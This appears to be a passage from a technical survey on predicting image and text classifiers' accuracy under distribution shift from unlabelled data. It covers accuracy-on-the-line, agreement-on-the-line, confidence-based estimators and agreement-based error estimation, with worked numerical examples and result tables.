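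$$\left|\Phi^{-1}(A_T)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\Phi^{-1}(A_S)\right|\le\frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{d}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, where $d$ is the number of input features. Suppose $\alpha=0.7$, $\beta=0.5$ and $\gamma=\sigma=1$. A classifier with 90% source accuracy then has a target accuracy of about 81.5%. With 100 features, the 95% bound allows anything from about 78% to 85%, but with 100,000 features the allowed deviation is only about 0.1 points.

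The proof depends on the shift having a random direction, which is unlikely to favour one classifier over another when there are many features. The proof fails if the shift mainly affects a feature that some classifiers use and others ignore.

A change in the covariance of the features can also weaken the linear relationship between source and target accuracy. Miller and colleagues tested this prediction by adding noise to CIFAR-10 images. The linear fit had an R² of 0.44 when the noise was independent in each pixel, and 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the images. The theory therefore explains one exception, but it does not show that real shifts usually meet its conditions.

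### Choosing among a few good models

A high R² over a wide pool of models is weak evidence that source accuracy ranks the best few correctly. Suppose R² is 0.995 for the CIFAR-10.1 line and about two thirds of the pool have target accuracies between 64% and 91%. If deviations from the line are independent and normally distributed, a good model's target accuracy typically differs from the line's prediction by 0.7 points.

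If two candidates have source accuracies of 95.0% and 95.5%, the line predicts a difference of 0.8 points in target accuracy, and the second candidate is better on the target with a probability of about 80%. If the second candidate's source accuracy is only 95.1%, that probability falls to about 56%. Some of the scatter comes from the limited size of the test sets, so the true ranking may be easier to predict than these probabilities suggest.

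D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, studied the extreme case in which models have nearly the same source accuracy. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out source data but behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 networks on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, the number that determines random choices such as the initial weights.

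| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| ObjectNet, objects in varied settings | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

If accuracies on pixelated images follow a bell curve, the best of the 50 models would be about five points above the average. Source accuracy is little help in finding that model. For every corruption shown, the 95% interval for the correlation with ImageNet accuracy included zero. On ObjectNet, the rank correlation was 0.22 (interval −0.06 to 0.47). It was higher, at 0.47, for 30 larger networks pretrained on another image collection, so source accuracy can be informative even among similarly accurate models.

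The same problem appeared when D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, again changing only the random initialisation. Performance varied more between models on images from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test images. Two of the models had nearly identical calibration on the familiar cameras but clearly different calibration on the new one.

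### When higher source accuracy means lower target accuracy

A spurious feature helps predict the label in the source but not reliably in the target. Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) gives the example of photographs in which cows usually stand on grass and camels on sand. Suppose one model classifies the animals by shape and is right on 90% of images in both domains. A second model classifies them by background, which matches the animal in 95% of source images but only 60% of target images. Source accuracy ranks the second model five points higher, although that model is 30 points less accurate on the target.

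The background can become less reliable without reversing the ranking. If it matched the animal in 92% of target images, the second model would still be better. A reversal depends on how much the spurious feature weakens compared with other features, and source accuracy does not measure this.

Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found such reversals on Camelyon17. They retrained the final layer of each of ten pretrained networks with ten random seeds, for one to ten passes through the data. Among the retrained versions of nearly every network, target accuracy tended to fall as source accuracy rose. Because the source accuracies covered only a narrow range, the researchers also trained final layers with a method that encourages reliance on different features. This made the decline much clearer, though in some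 cases target accuracy rose with source accuracy before it fell.

Inverse patterns appeared to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. On two of these, one of scientific papers from different periods and one of birds against land or water backgrounds, the checkpoint with the highest source accuracy was often not the best on the target. Earlier studies had generally not reported such patterns. Teney and colleagues show that the choice of models can hide them. When they kept only models trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the points formed a vertical band and the decline was no longer visible. Discarding models with lower source accuracy has a similar effect, because it removes the models that could reveal a trade-off. Their experiments establish that inverse patterns occur on real data, but not how common they are.

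Wrong labels in the source data can also reverse the relationship between source and target accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses images of digits whose colour is correlated with the label, and tests models on correctly labelled digits with a weaker correlation. Source and target accuracy rose together when few source labels were wrong, but moved in opposite directions when many were. The reversal also occurred on a modified satellite dataset with noisy labels, but the relationship stayed positive when training stopped before the models had fitted the noisy labels exactly.

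One possible remedy is to choose models by average group accuracy, which gives equal weight to groups such as cows on grass and cows on sand. This requires group labels and enough examples of the rare combinations. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested datasets in which most minority groups had only two examples. Validation accuracy greatly overstated test accuracy, and selecting by it sometimes led to the wrong hyperparameters. A model that is right on half of such examples has a 25% chance of getting both right, so a search over 20 equally poor settings would produce about five that score 100% on that group.

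### Do benchmarks favour the line?

How often accuracy on the line appears in benchmarks may not reflect how often it occurs in practice. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) derives conditions under which a shift reveals a model's reliance on spurious features, and shows that accuracy on the line disappears under those conditions. Most of the leading benchmarks it examined still showed the line. The paper concludes that these benchmarks do not test robustness to spurious features, so good results on them are weak evidence about shifts that involve such features.

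In a medical example from Stanford HAI, many images of collapsed lungs contained a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that detects the tube can have high source accuracy but miss the condition in patients who have not yet been treated. A developer who expects such a shift has little reason to trust source accuracy to rank models correctly.

Higher source accuracy can predict higher accuracy on the target as a whole but lower accuracy on a large part of it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched benchmark targets for subsets where this reversal occurs, and some of those they found contained more than half of the target examples. For instance, a model could be four points less accurate than its rival on 55% of the target and eight points more accurate on the rest,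 which makes it 1.4 points more accurate overall. Because the researchers searched for these subsets, their size does not show how often a typical group of users would be affected. Choosing by overall accuracy could still be a mistake if the subset contains the cases that matter most.

### Agreement on the line

Checking whether accuracies lie on a line requires target labels. Baek and colleagues found that agreement rates between neural networks, which require no labels, often lie on nearly the same line. Their simpler method, ALine-S, uses this to estimate target accuracy:

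1. Measure each model's accuracy on labelled source validation data.
2. For every pair of models, measure how often they predict the same class on source inputs and on target inputs.
3. Apply the probit transformation to these agreement rates and fit a line that predicts target agreement from source agreement.
4. Check how closely the pairs follow the line.
5. Put each model's transformed source accuracy into the line's equation and convert the result back to a percentage.

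On CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. It predicts a target accuracy of 81.4% for a model with 90% source accuracy, while the accuracy line predicts 80.6%.

ALine-S cannot improve on source accuracy for choosing a model. If the slope is positive, it always ranks models the same way source accuracy does. The method adds an estimate of target accuracy and a check on the criterion itself, since Baek and colleagues propose trusting source accuracy only when the agreement rates follow a line.

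The second method, ALine-D, can change the ranking because it also uses each model's own agreement rates. Let $r_{ij}$ be the amount by which models $i$ and $j$ lie above the fitted agreement line on the probit scale. With three models, ALine-D adds $r_{12}+r_{13}-r_{23}$ to the transformed estimate for model 1. A model therefore moves up if it agrees with the others on the target more than the line predicts. ALine-D would penalise a model that is right where the others share a mistake.

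| Target | R² of accuracy | R² of agreement | Average error, ALine-S | Average error, ALine-D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 1.2 points | 1.1 points |
| CIFAR-10.2, another repeat collection | 0.999 | 0.996 | 3.9 points | 3.9 points |
| ImageNet repeat collection | 0.997 | 0.993 | 2.1 points | 2.1 points |
| Satellite images | 0.998 | 0.995 | 1.4 points | 1.3 points |
| Camelyon17 | 0.263 | 0.226 | 8.3 points | 5.5 points |
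| Wildlife photographs | 0.738 | 0.424 | 6.0 points | 5.0 points |

The check correctly gives a warning on the last two targets. It gives none on CIFAR-10.2 because each set of points follows a line almost perfectly, even though the two lines differ. For a model with 90% source accuracy, the agreement line predicts 80.2% target accuracy, while the accuracy line predicts 75.7%. This doesn't affect the ranking, but a developer who needed at least 80% accuracy would wrongly accept the model.

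ALine-D also works on checkpoints from a single training run, where its accuracy estimates are off by an average of 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on the ImageNet repeat collection. In another test, Baek and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.995 between its estimates and true accuracy, but that test followed one network across many kinds of image corruption, so it measured how well the method ranks targets for a single model rather than how well it ranks different models.

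### An empirical regularity, not a theorem

The link between the accuracy line and the agreement line cannot hold for every shift, because agreement rates, like all unlabelled evidence, stay the same when only the target labels change. With two classes, reversing every target label turns a rising accuracy line into a falling one. The agreement line would not change, but source accuracy would then rank the models in reverse order of their target accuracy.

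In tests by Baek and colleagues, the accuracy and agreement lines had matching slopes and intercepts only for neural networks. On foggy CIFAR-10 images, other kinds of model, such as random forests, followed the same accuracy line as the networks, but their agreement rates followed a different line.

Among neural networks, the match also depends on how the models differ. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) examines foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) after light training on a specific task. Versions of one foundation model may make very similar mistakes, so their agreement on the target can be too high. Starting each version with a different random final layer reduced this problem, but changing only the order or selection of training examples did not. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ALine-D's average error was 15% of the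 true accuracy with random final layers, 37% with different data orders and 36% with different data subsets.

ALine-D was often accurate on language tasks when the models were suitably varied. Its average error was 2.9% of the true value on one text classification shift and 1.6% to 6.3% on four question-answering shifts. The error was larger on images, at 13% to 18% across four shifts between picture styles, such as artwork and product photographs. These figures exclude shifts where the agreement rates had an R² of 0.95 or less, including Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs. ALine-D was also unreliable for pretrained models used without further training.

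## What does a model's confidence reveal about its target accuracy?

A model's average confidence on target inputs equals its target accuracy if the model is calibrated on the target. Nobody can check that without target labels, so most methods instead assume something about how confidence and accuracy change together. These methods have often estimated accuracy well on corrupted images and on new collections of familiar kinds of images. They overestimate it badly when the target contains new varieties of known classes. Ranking models by confidence is also risky, because an overconfident model can rank above a more accurate one.

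### Average confidence

Most classifiers output a probability for each class. The confidence $c(x)$ is the largest of these probabilities, and average confidence is its mean over the target inputs. If the model is calibrated on the target, its target accuracy $A_T$ is

$$\begin{aligned}A_T(h)&=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\big[\Pr(\text{correct}\mid c(x))\big]\\&=\mathbb E_{x\sim p_T}\big[c(x)\big]\end{aligned}$$

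The first line averages the accuracy at each confidence level, and the second uses calibration to replace that accuracy with the confidence itself.

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) make this argument in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, but they found that average confidence overestimates accuracy in practice because modern networks are often overconfident. The usual remedy is temperature scaling, which divides the network's raw class scores by a number $T$ before converting them to probabilities. A $T$ above 1 lowers confidence without changing the predicted class. The developer chooses $T$ on labelled source data, so temperature scaling improves the model's calibration on the source.

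Calibration on the source does not ensure calibration on the target. In the two-group example, model 1 is right on 95% of group A and 70% of group B. Suppose two versions of it make the same predictions but report different confidence:

| | 90% confidence on every input | 95% in group A, 70% in group B |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence on the source | 90% | 90% |
| Source accuracy | 90% | 90% |
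| Average confidence on the target | 90% | 77.5% |
| Target accuracy | 77.5% | 77.5% |

Both versions are perfectly calibrated on the source, but only the second stays calibrated on the target. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove when calibration carries over under covariate shift. Among inputs that receive the same confidence, the average true probability of each class must be the same in the source and the target. The first version doesn't meet this condition because the inputs with 90% confidence come mostly from group A in the source and mostly from group B in the target.

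The condition can hold even when the input distribution changes. In one of the paper's examples, the centre of the inputs moves from −0.5 to 0.5, but calibration is unaffected because the model's confidence and the true class probabilities depend only on an input's distance from zero. Checking the condition requires the true class probabilities, which the paper estimates with an extra classifier trained on source labels. The accuracy of that estimate on the target data depends on how well the covariate shift assumption holds.

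### Difference of confidences

A weaker assumption is that the model is exactly as overconfident on the target as on the source. The difference of confidences then gives the target accuracy:

$$\hat A_T=A_S-(C_S-C_T)$$

Here $C_S$ and $C_T$ are the average confidences on source and target. If a model has 90% source accuracy, 96% source confidence and 84% target confidence, the estimated target accuracy is 90 − (96 − 84) = 78%. Average target confidence alone would give 84%.

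Guillory and colleagues also used regression to predict the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. They fitted the regression to labeled, artificially corrupted ImageNet images and applied it to natural shifts such as sketches and video frames. It reduced the estimation error by 46% compared with other methods. On the natural shifts, regressions on distances between source and target features did worse than plain average confidence. The confidence regression relies on accuracy falling with confidence on the new target much as it does on corrupted images.

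### Average thresholded confidence

Garg and colleagues use confidence to count likely mistakes. Their method, average thresholded confidence, has three steps:

1. Give every source validation input a score $s(x)$, which is either the model's confidence or its negative entropy. Negative entropy is high when the model puts most of the probability on one class.
2. Find the threshold $t$ at which the share of source inputs scoring below $t$ equals the source error.
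3. Report the share of target inputs scoring below $t$ as the estimated target error.

$$\Pr_{x\sim p_S}[s(x)<t]=R_S(h),\qquad \hat R_T(h)=\Pr_{x\sim p_T}[s(x)<t]$$

Suppose a model misclassifies 100 of 1,000 source inputs. The developer sets the confidence threshold so that 100 source inputs fall below it. If 250 of 1,000 target inputs fall below the same threshold, the estimated target error is 25%.

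The inputs below the threshold need not be the ones the model gets wrong: it might misclassify only 60 of those 100 source inputs. Its other 40 mistakes would then lie above the threshold, equal in number to the 40 correct predictions below it. The target estimate is right if these two counts are also equal on the target. If the model classifies 100 of the 250 target inputs below the threshold correctly and makes 100 mistakes above it, the true error is 25%. If it makes 200 mistakes above the threshold, the true error is 35%, but the estimate is still 25%. The general result on identifiability implies that no choice of threshold can avoid this problem for every shift.

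### A setting in which the threshold is provably right

Garg and colleagues prove that the method works in a simple problem with two classes and two features, one reliable and one spurious. The reliable feature is positive in one class and negative in the other, and its size is evenly spread over a range. The spurious feature is either +1 or −1 and usually matches the class. The target differs from the source only in how often the spurious feature matches.

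Suppose the reliable feature's size runs from 0.1 to 1.1. A classifier adds 0.4 times the spurious feature to the reliable one and predicts the class from the sign of the sum. It makes mistakes only on misleading inputs, where the spurious feature points to the wrong class, and only when the reliable feature's size is below 0.4. It therefore misclassifies 30% of misleading inputs.

The classifier's confidence depends on how far the sum is from zero, and the threshold corresponds to a distance of 0.15. Misleading inputs fall below it when their reliable feature is between 0.25 and 0.55, which is again 30% of them. Inputs that aren't misleading never fall below it, because their sum is at least 0.5 from zero. If 20% of source inputs are misleading, the error rate and the share of inputs below the threshold are both 6%. If 70% of target inputs are misleading, both are 21%.

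The proof works because the shift changes how many inputs are misleading but not what the misleading inputs are like. Garg and colleagues show that the method can overestimate accuracy if the reliable feature covers a narrower range in the target. If its size now runs only from 0.1 to 0.5, the classifier is wrong on 75% of misleading inputs, but only 62.5% of them fall below the threshold. With 70% misleading inputs, the true error is 52.5%, while the estimated error is about 44%. In this example, the estimate is exact as long as the top of the range is at least 0.55.

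### The 2022 tests

Garg and colleagues tested the method on image and text datasets, applying each fixed model to many targets. They used target labels only to measure the error of the estimates. The table gives the average absolute difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, for one network architecture after temperature scaling. The thresholded method uses negative entropy.

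| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.02 | 5.76 | 0.80 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.51 | 7.90 | 4.89 |
| Satellite images, later years and separate regions | 12.84 | 4.45 | 2.72 |
| Living-17, familiar subpopulations | 10.46 | 10.14 | 4.21 |
| Living-17, unseen subpopulations | 26.11 | 25.73 | 11.39 |
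| Nonliving-26, familiar subpopulations | 16.14 | 15.58 | 10.26 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations | 29.87 | 29.31 | 18.26 |

Living-17 and Nonliving-26 group ImageNet's classes into 17 and 26 broader ones. With unseen subpopulations, the source and target contain different members of each broad class, as if a model learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. Every method did much worse here, but the thresholded method was still the best of the three.

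On Living-17, Garg and colleagues fitted a regression to the difference of confidences using labelled shifts with familiar subpopulations, then applied it to unseen subpopulations. The regression reduced the average error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but the thresholded method had a lower error of 10.2 points without any regression.

### Estimators from 2025 and 2026

A single threshold doesn't account for the fact that a model's overconfidence can differ between classes. Suppose a model is overconfident by 5 points when it predicts a common class and underconfident by 20 points when it predicts a rare one. If 80% of its source predictions are the common class, the two errors cancel and its average confidence matches its accuracy. If its target predictions are split evenly between the two classes, its average confidence is 7.5 points below its accuracy.

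In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) therefore fit a separate correction or threshold for each predicted class. They tested this on two image collections with artificially rare classes and on skin-lesion images, with one dataset for training and seven others as targets. Averaged over the three tasks, separate thresholds reduced the error of average thresholded confidence from 4.38 to 3.50 points, or from 4.45 to 2.93 with temperature scaling. Across the three tasks and all four methods the paper adapted, class-specific corrections reduced the average error from 6.64 to 5.81 points. They helped more when rare classes became common, reducing the average error from 27.0 to 21.7 points on a target containing only the two rarest classes. Estimates of sensitivity, the share of a class's members that the model finds, were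 still off by 15 points on average.

Another approach also considers how the predictions are spread over the classes, which Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals*, call dispersity. A model that confidently puts almost every target input in one class has a high average confidence, but it must be wrong about most inputs if the classes are equally common. The nuclear norm combines confidence and dispersity in one score. Let $P$ be a table with a row for each of $m$ target inputs and a column for each of $k$ classes, filled with the predicted probabilities. The score is

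$$\frac{\lVert P\rVert_*}{\sqrt{\min(m,k)\,m}}$$

where $\lVert P\rVert_*$ is the sum of the table's singular values. With two classes, fully confident predictions split evenly between them score 1. Fully confident predictions of a single class score 0.71, and a 50/50 prediction on every input scores 0.5.

Deng and colleagues measured how well scores based on a fixed model's predictions follow its accuracy across targets. The average R² was 0.98 for the nuclear norm, 0.89 for average thresholded confidence and 0.86 for average confidence. However, converting the nuclear norm to an accuracy estimate requires a regression on labelled shifted data, such as corrupted source images.

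The nuclear norm rewards an even spread of predictions across classes, which is a mistake when the classes are not equally common. If 90% of target inputs belong to one of two classes, a perfect and fully confident model scores 0.89. An equally confident model that puts half the inputs in each class scores 1 but is wrong on at least 40% of them. In Deng and colleagues' tests, the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class was less than 0.4 times as common as the most common one. Average confidence and the difference of confidences were less affected.

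A third approach uses a second model. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses CLIP, a foundation model that matches images with text. Its method, FRAP, rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the model under test, then averages the two models' probabilities, giving more weight to the more confident model on each input. An input scores high when the tested model's prediction agrees with this average, and a threshold set on source data turns the scores into an error estimate.

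The same paper compared the main methods on 18 combinations of source and target. Confidence optimal transport, one of the rivals, measures how much the predicted probabilities would have to change to become certain predictions in given class proportions. Its thresholded version counts the inputs that would have to change most. Average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | All 18 settings | Living-17, unseen subpopulations | Nonliving-26, unseen subpopulations |
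|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 12.30 | 22.11 | 19.46 |
| Difference of confidences | 12.70 | 22.43 | 20.27 |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.48 | 9.26 | 8.85 |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.65 | 13.94 | 11.34 |
| Thresholded optimal transport | 6.72 | 7.75 | 5.83 |
| FRAP with CLIP | 6.53 | 5.37 | 6.66 |

FRAP had the lowest average error overall but was the best method in only six settings. Replacing CLIP's output with random probabilities raised that average only to 8.10 points, so CLIP contributes modestly to FRAP's accuracy.

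Estimation error also depends heavily on which models are tested. On natural shifts from CIFAR-10, average thresholded confidence was off by about 3 points in the 2022 tests but by about 13 in this comparison. The 2022 tests used fully trained models, while this comparison included checkpoints from different stages of training, which a developer may also have to choose among.

### Confidence on unseen subtypes

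*Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu, 2026) examines why unseen subpopulations are so difficult. The researchers trained networks to recognise broad categories from some subtypes and tested them on others. Accuracy fell by 29–40 points on three benchmarks (CIFAR-100, a 25-category version of ImageNet, and the pair Living-17 and Nonliving-26) and by 7–13 points on a fourth, of plant and animal species. Confidence fell by only 2–16 points across all four. On Living-17, one network's accuracy dropped from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its average confidence dropped from 93.4% to 84.4%. Subtracting the difference of confidences, 9 points, from the original accuracy gives an estimate of about 80%, some 23 points too high.

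Confidence can fall by different amounts for the same loss of accuracy. Su and colleagues corrupted images of familiar subtypes until accuracy had fallen as much as it did on unseen subtypes. Confidence fell by an average of 17.3 points on the corrupted images and 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. A rule for predicting accuracy from confidence that was learned on corrupted images will therefore overestimate accuracy on new subtypes. On the ImageNet version, where accuracy fell by about 30 points, confidence fell by 18.6 points under corruption and 10.8 on unseen subtypes. A developer who applied the ratio from the corrupted images to that 10.8-point fall would estimate an accuracy loss of only about 18 points.

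Temperature scaling on familiar subtypes reduced the calibration error on Living-17's unseen subtypes only from 27.6 to 19.6 points. On the unseen subtypes, confidence was also worse at separating correct predictions from mistakes. That separation depends on the order of the scores, so rescaling cannot repair it. Confidence did not reliably identify unseen subtypes either. A cutoff that flagged 5% of familiar inputs caught at most 16% of unseen ones.

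Broader training data seem to be a better remedy. Calibration stayed fairly good on new subtypes of categories that had many subtypes in the source data, such as dogs, which had 117. When Su and colleagues raised the number of training subtypes per category from one to four without adding images, calibration error on unseen subtypes increased by 23 points instead of 31. Pretraining on ImageNet also reduced this increase.

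### Ranking models with different calibration

Ranking models by average confidence can place one above another even when their predictions are identical. Dividing a model's raw scores by a very small temperature pushes its confidence towards 100% without changing any predicted class. The altered copy then ranks above the original, although the two are equally accurate.

Average confidence can select the wrong model even when every candidate is calibrated on the source. Take the version of model 1 that reports 90% confidence on every input, and suppose model 2 reports 90% in group A and 85% in group B. Both are calibrated on the source. Average confidence on the target is 90% for model 1 and 86.5% for model 2, so model 1 is selected, but its true accuracy is 77.5% and model 2's is 86.5%. The difference of confidences also selects model 1, because it equals average confidence when source confidence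 matches source accuracy.

The difference of confidences can still rank models correctly when its estimates are far too high, provided that overconfidence grows by a similar amount in each model. Su and colleagues' results for five networks on Nonliving-26 illustrate this. The fourth column shows the result of applying the formula to their figures.

| Network | Accuracy on familiar subtypes | Average confidence on unseen subtypes | Difference-of-confidences estimate | True accuracy on unseen subtypes |
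|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 84.1% | 74.6% | 68.7% | 46.5% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.0% | 71.8% | 67.8% | 45.3% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 80.9% | 76.6% | 67.7% | 42.9% |
| AlexNet | 75.7% | 64.3% | 59.9% | 39.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 63.2% | 76.0% | 54.7% | 30.3% |

The estimates are 20 to 25 points too high but rank all five networks correctly. Ranking by average confidence puts the third-best network first and the worst one second. Accuracy on familiar subtypes also ranks all five correctly, so a developer would have gained nothing from looking at confidence in this case.

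Deng and colleagues compared rankings on much larger pools, each with 45 or more models. The table gives the rank correlation between each score and true target accuracy, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| Target | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet repeat collection | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| ImageNet, average of six targets | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
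| CIFAR-10 with heavy noise | 0.05 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| Wildlife photographs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours, new hospital) | 0.19 | 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The comparison does not include source accuracy, so it cannot show how much confidence adds to that simpler criterion. The difference of confidences and the thresholded method both use source accuracy. They rank models almost perfectly on the ImageNet repeat collection, but Miller and colleagues had already found that source accuracy predicts target accuracy almost perfectly there. On Camelyon17, source accuracy predicts target accuracy poorly, and neither method ranks models much better than chance. The nuclear norm, which uses no source labels, does much better there, perhaps because it penalises models that put too many images in one class.

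## What does agreement between models reveal about their errors?

We can infer models' error rates from how often they agree only if we know how their errors are related. If three two-class classifiers make mistakes independently, their agreement rates determine the error rate of each. But models trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes, and without labels we cannot tell a shared mistake from a shared correct answer. Estimates that assume independence are then usually too optimistic and can rank the best model last.

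### Three classifiers with independent errors

Two classifiers that choose between two classes agree on an input when both are right or both are wrong. Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be their target errors. If their mistakes are independent, their agreement rate is

$$a_{12}=(1-e_1)(1-e_2)+e_1e_2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad 2a_{12}-1=(1-2e_1)(1-2e_2)$$

This is one equation with two unknowns. A third classifier adds one unknown and two equations, which makes the system solvable:

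$$(1-2e_1)^2=\frac{(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{13}-1)}{2a_{23}-1}$$

Suppose classifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74% of target inputs, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The three values of $2a-1$ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24, so $1-2e_1$ is the square root of 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24, which is 0.8. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 gives $1-2e_2 = 0.6$ and $1-2e_3 = 0.4$. The error rates are therefore 10%, 20% and 30%.

The square root could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 10%, 20% and 30% would produce the same agreement rates, because reversing every prediction of all three classifiers doesn't change how often they agree. Platanios, Blum and Mitchell, in *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, derive this solution and assume that the classifiers do better than chance. In the example, knowing this about one classifier would be enough, because all three pairs agree more than half the time, which means that either all three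 classifiers beat chance or none does.

The calculation uses no source data, so the target's inputs, class proportions and even label probabilities for a given input can differ from the source's in any way, as long as the classifiers' errors on the target are independent and the classifiers still beat chance there.

The method needs classifiers that are clearly better than chance. Suppose classifier 3 is right on only 52% of inputs, so it should agree with classifier 2 on 51.2%. With 10,000 inputs, ordinary sampling error could lead the developer to measure 51.7% instead, which would raise the estimated error of classifier 1 from 10% to 16%.

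### When models share mistakes

Three copies of one model always agree, so every value of $2a-1$ is 1. The formula then estimates each copy's error as 0%, even if the model is wrong on 30% of inputs.

Partly shared mistakes cause a similar problem. Suppose three models each have an error rate of 20%. All three fail on the same difficult 10% of inputs and err independently on the rest. Each pair agrees on 82% of inputs, so the formula estimates an error rate of 9.9%, which leaves out almost all of the shared mistakes.

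Shared errors can also reverse a ranking. Suppose models 1 and 2 are copies with 80% accuracy, and model 3 errs independently of them and has 90% accuracy. Model 3 agrees with each copy on 74% of inputs, while the copies agree with each other on all inputs, so ranking by average agreement places the less accurate copies above model 3.

| | True error | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 20% | 0% |
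| Model 2, a copy of model 1 | 20% | 0% |
| Model 3 | 10% | 26% |

Developers seldom compare exact copies of a model, but neighbouring checkpoints from one training run can be nearly identical. A pool with many similar checkpoints and one different model would put the different model at a disadvantage, even if it were better.

A fourth model makes it possible to test whether the errors are independent. If they all are, $(2a_{12}-1)(2a_{34}-1)$ must equal $(2a_{13}-1)(2a_{24}-1)$, apart from sampling error. A clear difference between the two products shows that the errors are not all independent. Models with dependent errors can still pass the test, as four copies of one model do.

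### Estimating the error rates of several observers

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated observers' error rates from patient records for which the true answers were unknown. Their method uses expectation-maximisation to alternate between estimating the probability of each possible true answer and updating the observers' error rates.

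An observer's error rate may depend on the true answer, and the simple formula does not allow for this. Suppose half of all patients have a disease. Each of three doctors recognises 60% of the ill patients and never gives a false alarm, and their mistakes are independent among the ill. Each doctor's error rate is 20%, but the formula gives 14%. All the mistakes are on ill patients, so any two doctors are both wrong on 8% of all patients, compared with 4% if their errors were independent overall.

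We can recover the true share of patients who are ill by also counting how often all three doctors report the disease. One doctor reports it in 30% of patients, both doctors in a given pair in 18%, and all three in 10.8%. Each additional doctor multiplies the share by 0.6, which is the detection rate, so the share who are ill is 30% divided by 0.6, or 50%.

In general, this problem has seven unknowns: two error rates for each doctor and the share of ill patients. The three doctors' yes-or-no answers have eight possible combinations, whose shares add up to 100%, so the data supply seven independent numbers. With two doctors, the data would supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns.

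Donmez, Lebanon and Balasubramanian (2010), in *Unsupervised Supervised Learning I*, applied similar reasoning to trained classifiers, including classifiers that face a new domain. They assume that the developer knows the class proportions in the target, for example from published disease frequencies. This can make even a single classifier's accuracy identifiable. If a two-class classifier has the same error rate in both classes, its accuracy is

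$$\frac{p-m}{2p-1}$$

where $p$ is the true share of class 1 and $m$ is the share of inputs that the classifier assigns to class 2. With $p$ = 75% and $m$ = 35%, the accuracy is 80%. Under label shift, a developer uses known error rates to find unknown class proportions, and this formula does the reverse. It gives no answer when the classes are equally common, because a classifier with equal error rates then predicts each class half the time, however accurate it is.

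In a simulation with a true accuracy of 75%, Donmez and colleagues estimated accuracy at 66.3% from 100 inputs, 80.6% from 250 and 76.5% from 500. Estimating the accuracy of several classifiers together requires fewer inputs if their predictions are independent within each class. The framework can also include dependence between pairs of classifiers, but this requires many more parameters. In experiments on real data, Donmez and colleagues often found it adequate to assume independence.

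Platanios and colleagues tried to do without independence and without known class proportions. Without independence, as shown earlier, the agreement rate of two classifiers depends on how often both are wrong as well as on their individual errors. Three classifiers therefore have seven unknown error rates (three individual, three for pairs and one for all three), but there are only three independent agreement rates. Infinitely many solutions fit. The method chooses the one with the least dependence between errors, by minimising

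$$\sum_{|A|\ge2}\Big(e_A-\prod_{i\in A}e_i\Big)^2$$

where $A$ runs over all groups of at least two classifiers and $e_A$ is the share of inputs on which the whole group is wrong.

On two real datasets, the estimates were within a few percentage points of the true accuracies. One application was a system that learned categories such as "city" from text. Its classifiers relied on different evidence, so one might use a word's spelling, such as the ending "burgh", while another used the surrounding words, such as "mayor of". Such classifiers are more likely to make different mistakes than checkpoints of one network are. The method does not help with identical classifiers, because an error rate of 0% fits their perfect agreement and makes the measure of dependence zero, whatever their true error rate.

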